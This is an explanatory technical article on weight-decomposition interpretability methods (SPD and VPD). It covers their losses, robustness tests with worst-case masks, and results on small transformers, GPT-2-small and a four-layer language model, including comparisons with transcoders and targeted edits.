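By this count, VPD's main run stored about 1.28 billion r values, 19 times the number of weights in the target model.

Keeping the values also makes it harder for the search to exploit quirks of a single text. Each update typically moves an r value by 0.01 or less, so with three updates per training step, it takes 30 steps or more to go from 0 to 1. By then, the same position has held dozens of different texts, so a harmful setting can only build up if it does damage on many of them.

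VPD weights random and worst-case masks equally in the loss and applies subset routing to both. To see what the worst-case masks contribute, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without them, keeping everything else the same. The version with worst-case masks predicted text better, especially at small values of r, a corner of the allowed range that random draws almost never reach.

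Training could trap the stored r values in a setting that no longer does much damage, even though worse settings exist. The measured worst-case loss would then be lower than the true worst case. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new search on every batch and run it for more steps.

### Penalising subcomponents that do several jobs

A decomposition can pass every mask test and still combine unrelated mechanisms in one subcomponent. Suppose mechanism A reads the first coordinate of the input, mechanism B reads the second, and both write to the direction (1, 0). As matrices, A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and B has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their sum, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), is the column (1, 0) times the row (1, 1), so it also has rank one and can be a single subcomponent.

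The sum has rank one, but that does not make it simple, as with the earlier subcomponent that drives two ReLU neurons. The importance-minimality loss gives no reason to split the sum if no input uses both mechanisms, and the loss is lower with the mechanisms merged if some inputs use both.

Bushnaq and colleagues point to a theoretical construction called ping pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of 21 neurons. Only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form eight groups of eight that start from or end at the same neurons, so each group adds up to a rank-one matrix. The importance-minimality loss does not favor splitting these eight matrices into the 64 circuits.

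VPD's frequency-minimality loss, introduced earlier, supplies one:

L_frequency = (1/N) · Σ_c n_c · log₂(1 + n_c)

Here n_c is the sum of gᵖ for subcomponent c over the N tokens in a batch. The logarithm acts as a penalty per use, which is 5 for a subcomponent needed on 31 tokens and 10 for one needed on 1,023.

The incentive to separate two mechanisms is weak. Suppose 1,024 tokens in a batch need at least one of the two, and the mechanisms are equally common. At VPD's published coefficients, separating them lowers the combined penalty only if fewer than about 8% of those tokens need both.

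The derivation behind the logarithm starts from rounding errors. Storing a subcomponent's numbers with b bits of precision leaves an error proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. If the damage on each token that needs the subcomponent grows with the k-th power of this error, the total damage is proportional to n · 2⁻ᵏᵇ. Keeping the total below a fixed limit requires

b > (1/k) · log₂ n + a constant

With k = 2, a subcomponent needed on 16 times as many tokens requires two more bits per number. If a description must include those bits each time the subcomponent is used, the description's length grows with n · log₂ n. The argument assumes that a small error has the same effect for every subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that the formula is the best choice and expect that rank may also fail to measure simplicity in other ways.

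The frequency penalty provides most of the pressure towards sparsity, although its coefficient is only half that of the importance-minimality loss. At the end of the main run, the two penalties came to 1,102 before multiplication by the shared coefficient of 0.0002. An average of 205 subcomponents were active per token, so the importance-minimality loss can account for only about 205 of that total, and the frequency penalty for the remaining four fifths.

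The penalty also depends on the batch size, because n counts the tokens in a batch. Doubling the batch adds about 1 to each logarithm, which has the same effect as raising the importance coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0003. Anyone who changes the batch size may therefore have to retune that coefficient.

### The pronoun test

The clearest demonstration of worst-case masks uses a single prediction from the sentence "The princess lost her crown", where the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the subcomponents responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the trained decomposition and learned new importances for this prediction alone. One loss penalized a low probability of "her", and another penalized importances above zero.

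Since the subcomponents could no longer change, one might expect simpler masks to be good enough. The researchers tested this by running the search with three kinds of masks:

| Masks used in the search | Subcomponents kept | "her" with masks equal to g | "her" with random masks | "her" with worst-case masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to g | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
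| Random and worst-case | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece explanation is easy to understand. Four subcomponents carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", through the first layer and then the last layer's attention. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of pronouns. The explanation also works for "The lady lost her crown", where it gives "her" a probability of 0.895 with masks equal to g, though only 0.275 with random masks.

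The six subcomponents fail completely under worst-case masks. They can produce "her", but they cannot suppress other parts of the network that make different words more likely. Random masks leave those parts in a mixture that happens to do little harm, while a search for the worst mask can turn on the most harmful ones.

Even without the search, the probabilities reveal a problem. The six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.969, while the whole model gives it 0.586, so they must leave out something that lowers the probability. The 150-piece explanation has the same problem, giving 0.999 under random masks. The loss falls as the probability of "her" rises, even above the whole model's 0.586, so neither explanation accounts for the model's uncertainty.

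Some of the six subcomponents do matter. Removing the one that writes the attention result in the last layer changes the target model's top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost his crown", a search with masks equal to g again found six subcomponents, but the four that carry information from the noun were less specific to one gender. Running the princess sentence with these six produced "his", which suggests that the model treats male pronouns as the default. Small explanations can suggest hypotheses, even though they greatly understate how much of the network is involved.

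An experiment on closing brackets gives a more direct reason to trust the worst-case test. For the text "<u,v", the target model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. At the last token, the researchers removed the target model's subcomponents that write the output of the second layer's attention, which cut the probability to 0.015. They then removed the same subcomponents from the 158-piece explanation. With masks equal to g, the probability stayed at about 1, as if these subcomponents did nothing. Under worst-case masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the target model's result.

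Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the earlier work on finding subnetworks. Those methods usually learn a mask and use it as the ablation, so they don't test what happens when the excluded parts are partly present.

### How robust the decomposition is

The worst-case test also exposes weaknesses in VPD's own decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues ran new searches of different lengths on 128 sequences of 512 tokens and measured the KL divergence between the masked network's predictions and the target model's:

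| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all of the target model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.2. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8, if the divergence is averaged over the target model's predictions, as is usual. After 160 steps, the masked network is therefore much worse than a uniform guess, because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

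After a 20-step search the damage is moderate, and text generated with those masks still makes some sense. Longer searches show that the subcomponents labelled unimportant are not "truly irrelevant" in combination, although Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the search as helping to ensure that they are. The pronoun test used only four steps, although large ones, so a longer search might also push the 150-piece explanation below 0.443.

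### How much robustness is enough?

The case for demanding robustness is that, as described earlier, it lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If the subcomponents in set S₁ explain the output on input x₁ and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂, the two sets together should work for both inputs:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

A researcher could then explain how the network processes a few sentences containing pronouns, combine the results into an account of how it processes pronouns in general, and continue towards an explanation of the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

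Complete robustness, however, would rule out decompositions that seem correct. In theoretical models of superposition, a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons because only a few circuits are active at once. The inactive circuits add a little noise, but their contributions are unrelated and mostly cancel. The 1,000 subcomponents with shifts of 0.01 could be circuits of this kind. To keep the worst possible error to 0.05 or less, at most five subcomponents with upward shifts and five with downward shifts could have an importance of 0. The other 990 would have to count as active, so the decomposition would no longer be a short description.

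In evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues use one r value per subcomponent for the entire batch so that the search finds systematic flaws without exploiting such noise. The flaw in the copying network is systematic because fully turning on both subtracting pieces and turning off the unneeded copying pieces gives an error of 1 for all four directions. By contrast, if the direction of each small shift varies at random between inputs, a setting that removes the 500 downward shifts on one input gives a squared error of 25 on that input but an average of only 0.05 on others.

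The high divergences came from searches that already used shared r values, so noise that varies from token to token should have contributed little to them. It may still explain part of the result, because a search that sets almost 39,000 values on 65,536 tokens can partly adapt to that particular batch. Another possible cause is interference that pushes in the same direction on many inputs, which would not cancel out. Applying the masks from one batch to new text would help separate these possibilities, since damage from a systematic flaw should persist.

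Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest judging it by the ablations people want to perform. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents a model needs for biology and expect its behavior on other subjects to stay the same. These masks are chosen independently of the noise on any particular sentence about history, so they are unlikely to hit a rare bad combination there. A systematic flaw could still cause errors on many unrelated texts. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that inactive circuits slightly affect the output, so a description that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful.

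They also suggest directing the search towards combinations of subcomponents that other inputs in the same batch need. This would test the property that combined explanations depend on. With about 205 active subcomponents per token, merging the explanations of two tokens turns on at most 205 extra subcomponents and leaves more than 9,500 fully off. Random masks almost never produce this pattern, and nothing directs an unrestricted search towards it.

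## Results on transformers and small language models

The toy networks in the SPD paper contain no attention, so they did not test whether the method works on transformers. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith reported results from using SPD, with a few additions, on two transformers. In 2026, VPD decomposed a complete but small language model.

### SPD on a toy induction task

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. Christensen and Smith trained a tiny transformer to do only this. Its inputs are sequences of 64 tokens in which a special token, s, appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed the first s. For the sequence "7 s 4 9 2 s", the answer is 4.

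The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers, and it represents each token with 16 numbers. It needs both layers because the vector for the 4 initially contains no information about the token before it. In the first layer, the 4 attends to the s before it, which marks the 4 as a token that follows s. In the second layer, the final s attends to the marked 4 and copies it to the output.

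SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix and used 16 in total across the six:

| Matrix | Position where it matters | Average active there | Distinct subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, layer 1 | Answer token | 1.00 | 1 |
| Key, layer 1 | First s | 1.00 | 1 |
| Value, layer 1 | First s | 1.00 | 1 |
| Query, layer 2 | Final s | 1.00 | 1 |
| Key, layer 2 | Answer token | 1.00 | 1 |
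| Value, layer 2 | Answer token | 5.05 | 11 |

The subcomponents act where the two-step circuit uses them and almost nowhere else. The exception is the first layer's key subcomponent, which also counted as important on about 18% of randomly chosen tokens. Christensen and Smith believe the last value matrix uses more subcomponents because it has to distinguish 128 possible answers, too many for a single direction.

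The first layer's key subcomponent appears to match each token with the position directly after it, which would explain how the answer token attends to the s in front of it. If so, this attention should depend on the answer token's own position. Removing that position from the answer token's query reduced its attention to the s from 1.0 to 0.09.

The baseline split the matrices with singular value decomposition and repeatedly deleted the piece that mattered least. SPD matched the model's output with fewer pieces. The baseline is fairly easy to beat, because it uses the same pieces on every token, whereas SPD can use different ones for each.

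The decomposed model reproduced the original model's output almost exactly when the masks were equal to the importances, but as explained earlier, this is weak evidence that the decomposition is right. The attention pattern in the first layer also differed noticeably from the original, with a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. The decomposition's match with a circuit researchers already understood is better evidence.

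### SPD on two facts in GPT-2-small

Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2-small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They decomposed it using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", both of which the model completes correctly.

To discourage the shortcuts described earlier, they added a loss that picks a random set of layers, M, and masks only those:

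L_partial = (1/S) · Σₛ D( f(x | W′ˡ for layers in M, Wˡ for the rest), f(x | W) )

A second version of this loss uses masks equal to the importances. VPD's subset routing later used a similar idea, but to save forward passes.

After 20,000 training steps, 96 subcomponents were active across the two sentences. Three of them, all in the first MLP layer, were each active on only one of the sentences and strongly affected the answer. One responded to "obe" (the tokeniser splits "Kobe" in two), one to "Bryant" and one to "Woods".

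To test these subcomponents, Christensen and Smith removed their directions from the original model. If û and v̂ are a subcomponent's column and row scaled to length 1, the edit to the weight matrix is

W ← W − (ûᵀ W v̂) · û v̂ᵀ

For the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), removing the first subcomponent's direction deletes the 2 and leaves the 3. When subcomponents overlap, as they do in superposition, the edit also removes the part of any other subcomponent that shares both directions, so it is somewhat less precise than deleting one subcomponent.

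The edits sharply lowered the probability of the right sport for the targeted athlete and had little effect on the other athlete or on 100 unrelated facts written by GPT-5. For Bryant, the largest drop came from removing one direction at each part of his name. Christensen and Smith suggest that "Kobe" alone implies basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name. The edit didn't remove the association from sport to athlete, since the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

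They conclude that some facts originate as early as the first MLP layer. Causal tracing, an older technique for locating facts, had pointed to a range of layers from the first to the sixth. They also showed that an edit can work best in a layer that the model does not need for the fact, since deleting that whole layer left the prediction intact. The first MLP layer can't be checked this way because deleting it breaks the model completely, so the evidence for that layer comes only from the targeted edits.

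It is not entirely clear how much of GPT-2-small this experiment covered. Bushnaq and colleagues say it applied SPD to a single layer. Christensen and Smith do not list the matrices they decomposed, but their partial losses involve selecting among several decomposed layers, and they compare the 96 subcomponents with the size of the whole model. Either way, the result describes what the model does on two sentences. Nearly all of the model's other abilities remain in subcomponents that nothing in the experiment required SPD to separate. A subcomponent that seems specific to golf may also respond to many names or sports that neither sentence mentions.

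### VPD on a whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer transformer that they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. The model has 67 million parameters, six attention heads per layer and a context of 512 tokens. They decomposed 24 matrices, which contain 28 million of those parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use at the end.

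On average, 205 subcomponents are active on each token, about 2% of those in use. Of these, 92 are in the last layer and only 19 are in the second. A subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the active ones together contain 1% to 3% as many numbers as the 24 matrices. This is a large simplification if the active subcomponents account for the model's predictions.

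Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. They left out the Δ-components and set the masks in several ways:

| Masks | Cross-entropy loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, no masks | 2.71 | 100% |
| All equal to 1 | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
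| 1 if importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to the importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to choosing between about 15 equally likely tokens. With only the subcomponents that VPD labels important, the loss is 2.94, which corresponds to about 19 tokens. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 barely increases the loss, so subcomponents with importances below 0.1 contribute little. Raising it to 0.5 increases the loss by another 0.07, so subcomponents with importances between 0.1 and 0.5 do matter.

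The last column gives the share of total training compute the target model had used to reach the same loss. With only the important subcomponents, the decomposed model performs as well as the target model did 8 to 12% of the way through training.

This measure magnifies small differences near the end of training, when the loss falls very slowly. The first 8% of the compute brought the loss down to 3.02, and the other 92% reduced it by only 0.31. The difference between 2.71 and 2.72 corresponds to almost 18% of the compute. The percentages may also be slightly too high, because the target model's learning rate was still high early in training. A separate, shorter run that lowered the rate sooner would probably reach the same loss with less compute.

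Few other papers report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units that recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers a similar share while replacing every layer, though of a far smaller model. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

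Random masks do better than keeping only the important subcomponents, probably because they leave about half of each small effect in place. Worst-case masks do far more damage than anything in this table.

Bushnaq and colleagues list larger models as future work, which they expect will need better searches for worst-case masks and better predictors of importance. They also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Its subcomponents looked cleaner, but the text was much less varied.

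### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the closest alternative for MLP layers, since they also describe a layer's computation with a few active units. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds on the same language model. Per-layer transcoders replace each MLP layer separately. In cross-layer transcoders, a unit reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of several.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy loss rose for a given number of active units. Units are hard to count fairly because they differ between methods. A VPD subcomponent belongs to one of an MLP layer's two matrices, while a cross-layer unit affects several layers. A per-layer unit also has fewer parameters than a subcomponent (about 1,536 compared with 3,840). The researchers therefore counted active units per module, active units per reconstructed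 MLP layer, and total active parameters. VPD had a smaller rise in loss at the same sparsity by all three measures.

However, the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations, and VPD to reproduce the final output, which is closer to what the test measured. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final output as well, under three conditions. In the first, each transcoder receives inputs that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. In the second, it receives clean inputs from the original model. In the third, only one layer is replaced at a time.

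| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD loses its advantage when the objectives match. With clean inputs, for example, a per-layer transcoder with 16 active units raises the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders perform much worse in conditions they were not trained for, while VPD performs about as well as before.

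Bushnaq and colleagues explain this by later transcoders compensating for the errors of earlier ones. Suppose one transcoder outputs 0.9 where the original layer outputs 1. A later transcoder that always receives this error can learn to add the missing 0.1. If it is then given the original layer's output, it still adds 0.1, and the result is 1.1. The correction it learned reflects the earlier transcoder's error and gives a researcher no information about the original model.

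VPD's stability is a good sign for the same reason, but the stability may partly come from more varied training. VPD masks random sets of matrices at every step, so its training covers something like all three conditions, while none of the transcoders was trained on a mixture. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders. More data might improve the transcoders, but it would not necessarily fix their sensitivity to the test conditions.

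The loss increases for VPD are also higher than one would expect from the earlier table. Restricting only the MLP matrices raises the loss by 0.32 or more here, whereas keeping only the important subcomponents in all 24 matrices raised it by 0.23 in that table. The two evaluations must differ in some other way, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

### Can people tell what the subcomponents do?

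Many of VPD's subcomponents respond to a recognisable kind of text. In the second layer's attention, for instance, one key subcomponent responds to newlines and the ends of documents, and one value subcomponent responds to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but". Such examples are easy to cherry-pick, so Bushnaq and colleagues also ran an intruder test. They gave a language model several inputs on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it is inactive, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

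VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained to reproduce activations, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. This holds only if a subcomponent needs an importance above 0.1 to count as active. When any importance above zero counted, VPD scored much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues defend the threshold by pointing out that it hardly changes the model's predictions (2.95 instead of 2.94).

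The test measures whether the inputs have something in common, but not whether anyone can say what that is or whether the subcomponent's effect on the model fits the description. Bushnaq and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label each of the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents in about eight words, based on up to 30 examples. Some labels missed the main pattern. For example, the labels for two query subcomponents did not mention that they are mostly active right after the first token of a text.

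### Measuring feature splitting

The claim that VPD avoids feature splitting is easier to test, because splitting should make the number of subcomponents in use grow with the number available. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. The number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 in all four runs, and the sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. (This count includes only subcomponents that are active at least once per million tokens. The figure of 9,972 uses a different criterion, an average importance above 0.000001.)

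By contrast, when Bushnaq and colleagues increased the size of the transcoders from about 4,000 units to 32,000, nearly all of the additional units came into use. To check whether these units represented new features or fragments of old ones, they compared the directions in which units write. Of the units in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one close match in the larger one. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest.

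The second comparison is weaker evidence against splitting than it appears. A close match means a cosine similarity above 0.5, but VPD runs that differ only in their random seeds have an average best similarity of 0.48 for these directions. Many subcomponents may therefore have no close match in another run, which would keep the share with several matches low even if splitting occurs. The flat count does not have this problem, and it agrees with the earlier theoretical argument.

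Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including the toy models and the small model trained on children's stories. They have published the full capacity test for only one language model.

### How attention detects "it is"

Researchers have found attention layers hard to decompose with transcoders and sparse autoencoders, partly because one computation can be spread over several heads, each with its own queries, keys and softmax. A VPD subcomponent belongs to the whole query or key matrix, so it can act in all six heads at once.

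This makes it possible to split up the attention score, the raw number that determines how much one token draws on another. In head h, the score between the current token, with vector x, and an earlier token, with vector y, is a sum over all pairs of query and key subcomponents:

score = Σ (V_q · x) · (U_qʰ · R U_kʰ) · (V_k · y)

The first factor measures how strongly the query subcomponent responds to the current token, and the last measures how strongly the key subcomponent responds to the earlier token. The middle factor depends only on the weights and on R, a rotation that encodes the distance between the tokens. The second layer has 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use, so each head's score has 720 such terms, but only a few are large.

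Bushnaq and colleagues studied a query subcomponent that responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems". Its causal importance is high mainly when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "it is unusual" or "there are". When the verb follows "she" or "they", the subcomponent responds just as strongly, but removing it usually doesn't change the output.

This happens because the query subcomponent interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". As an illustration, suppose the query subcomponent's response to "is" equals 4, the first key subcomponent's response to "it" equals 3, and the middle factor is 0.5. The pair then adds 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 to the score. If the subject is "he", the key subcomponent's response is about 0, so the pair adds almost nothing and the query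 subcomponent has almost no effect.

The interaction is strongest in one head and weaker in a second, with almost none in the other four. Studying either of the first two heads alone would therefore miss part of the computation. Once the verb attends to "it" or "there", value subcomponents carry information about pronouns and dummy subjects to the verb. This information is useful because "it is" and "there is" tend to precede different kinds of text.

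The detector is crude. It does not distinguish the dummy subject in "it is unusual" from the real pronoun in "it is mine", and a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key subcomponents also overlap in function. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether a larger model would have a cleaner detector, or how later layers use the result.

For this detector, Bushnaq and colleagues rely on interaction strengths and example texts. They have stronger evidence for another pair in the same layer, which makes tokens attend to those just before them. Both subcomponents in this pair are active on more than 96% of tokens and have large weights in several heads. When they removed each query subcomponent in turn, only removing the one in this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

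The second pair also shows that VPD can find mechanisms that are almost always in use. However, one of the authors acknowledged in an online discussion that if a layer had several mechanisms active on every token, VPD's losses would give it no good way to separate them.

### Following a bracket through the layers

Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs to connect subcomponents in different layers. They estimate the direct effect of one subcomponent on another by multiplying the source's activation by its causal importance and by a gradient that is blocked from passing through any other subcomponent. This brings back gradient attributions, which SPD had abandoned as a way to measure importance. They acknowledge that these estimates can still be too small where the softmax is flat. This matters less than in APD, because the estimates only help to draw the graph and do not affect which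 subcomponents VPD learns.

One graph covers the earlier example, in which the model closes an angle bracket after "u,v". The two subcomponents that contribute most to this prediction are in the MLPs of the third and fourth layers. Removing the third-layer subcomponent from the target model reduces the probability of the closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.243, removing the fourth-layer one reduces it to 0.158, and removing both reduces it to 0.046. The model then gives more probability to other symbols, such as a round bracket. It apparently still represents that something needs closing, but not which symbol to use.

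Removing the third layer's attention output at the "v" has a similar effect. The probability of the angle bracket falls to 0.02, while that of a closing round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of a square bracket rises from 0.015 to 0.075.

The graph also led to a testable prediction. None of the query subcomponents involved seemed to depend on the comma, so Bushnaq and colleagues wondered whether the model would already predict a closing bracket after "u". A closing bracket was its top prediction there, with a probability of 0.119. They stress that such graphs show where information flows but are not enough to calculate the model's output.

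### Rewriting emoticons

If a subcomponent has one clear function, changing it should alter that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by making the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with the letter "o" after the eyes. Always predicting "o" after a colon would not work, since most colons are not part of emoticons.

The researchers found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix of the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon. They edited one of them without any training, keeping its row V so that it still responds to the same tokens and replacing its column U with a multiple of the direction that makes the model predict "o".

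For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small low-rank matrix to add to them. The adapters learned to predict "o" in the right places while preserving the model's predictions on the 20 tokens before and after. They trained one set on 10 examples and another on 947.

The LoRA adapters trained on 947 examples outperformed the manual edit, changing the model's predictions less both near emoticons and across the whole dataset. With 10 examples, the adapters did better than the manual edit near emoticons but worse across the dataset. The manual edit is therefore most useful when there are few labelled examples, or when someone wants to know exactly what has changed.

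Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents that seemed to deal only with emoticons. They also tried only one way of editing. They measured success only on tokens where the edited subcomponent is active. If the other five subcomponents handle some emoticons without it, the edit could miss those without lowering its score.

### Removing German with one number

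Later in 2026, one of the VPD authors tried an even smaller edit on the same decomposition, training only the masks of a few subcomponents to destroy the model's ability to predict German text without harming its English.

The first attempt adjusted the masks of 16 subcomponents, chosen by an automatic ranking of their connection to German. The edit worked, but it often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too, probably because most of the 16 responded to foreign languages in general, according to their labels. Only one, a value subcomponent in the last layer's attention, had a label that mentioned German alone. The second attempt therefore trained only that subcomponent's mask, a single number.

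The target was to raise the cross-entropy loss on German to 10.83, the loss of a model that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability, while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. The single mask reached this target after training on about four German tokens, while LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices, with about 55,000 trainable parameters, needed 32.

The two methods also differed in how they affected other languages. The training objective mistakenly protected only English, so neither method was penalized for damaging the rest. The LoRA adapters usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian seriously, while the single mask damaged Italian but left French and Spanish almost untouched. A closer look at the subcomponent's examples suggested that it also responds to Italian, so its label was incomplete.

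Restricting LoRA to the same matrix reduced the number of German tokens it needed, but it still needed more than four and still damaged the model's performance in the other languages. The result therefore depends on the direction that VPD found within the matrix as well as on the choice of matrix.

The comparison of four tokens with 32 is less impressive than it sounds, because VPD had already trained on billions of tokens, some of them German, and the labels came from examples of German text. The experiment also did not compare VPD with sparse autoencoders, which would have had the same advantage. When a reader asked about this, the author replied that a fair version would be hard to design, because an autoencoder's directions describe activations and do not specify an edit to the weights.

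The best solution also used a negative mask, which reverses the subcomponent's contribution instead of just removing it. VPD trains and tests only masks between 0 and 1, so its losses provide little evidence about the effect of a negative mask. The edit shows that this subcomponent strongly and fairly specifically influences German predictions, but not that the model's knowledge of German is stored there. Reversing one influential signal could spoil the predictions while leaving the model's other mechanisms for German intact.
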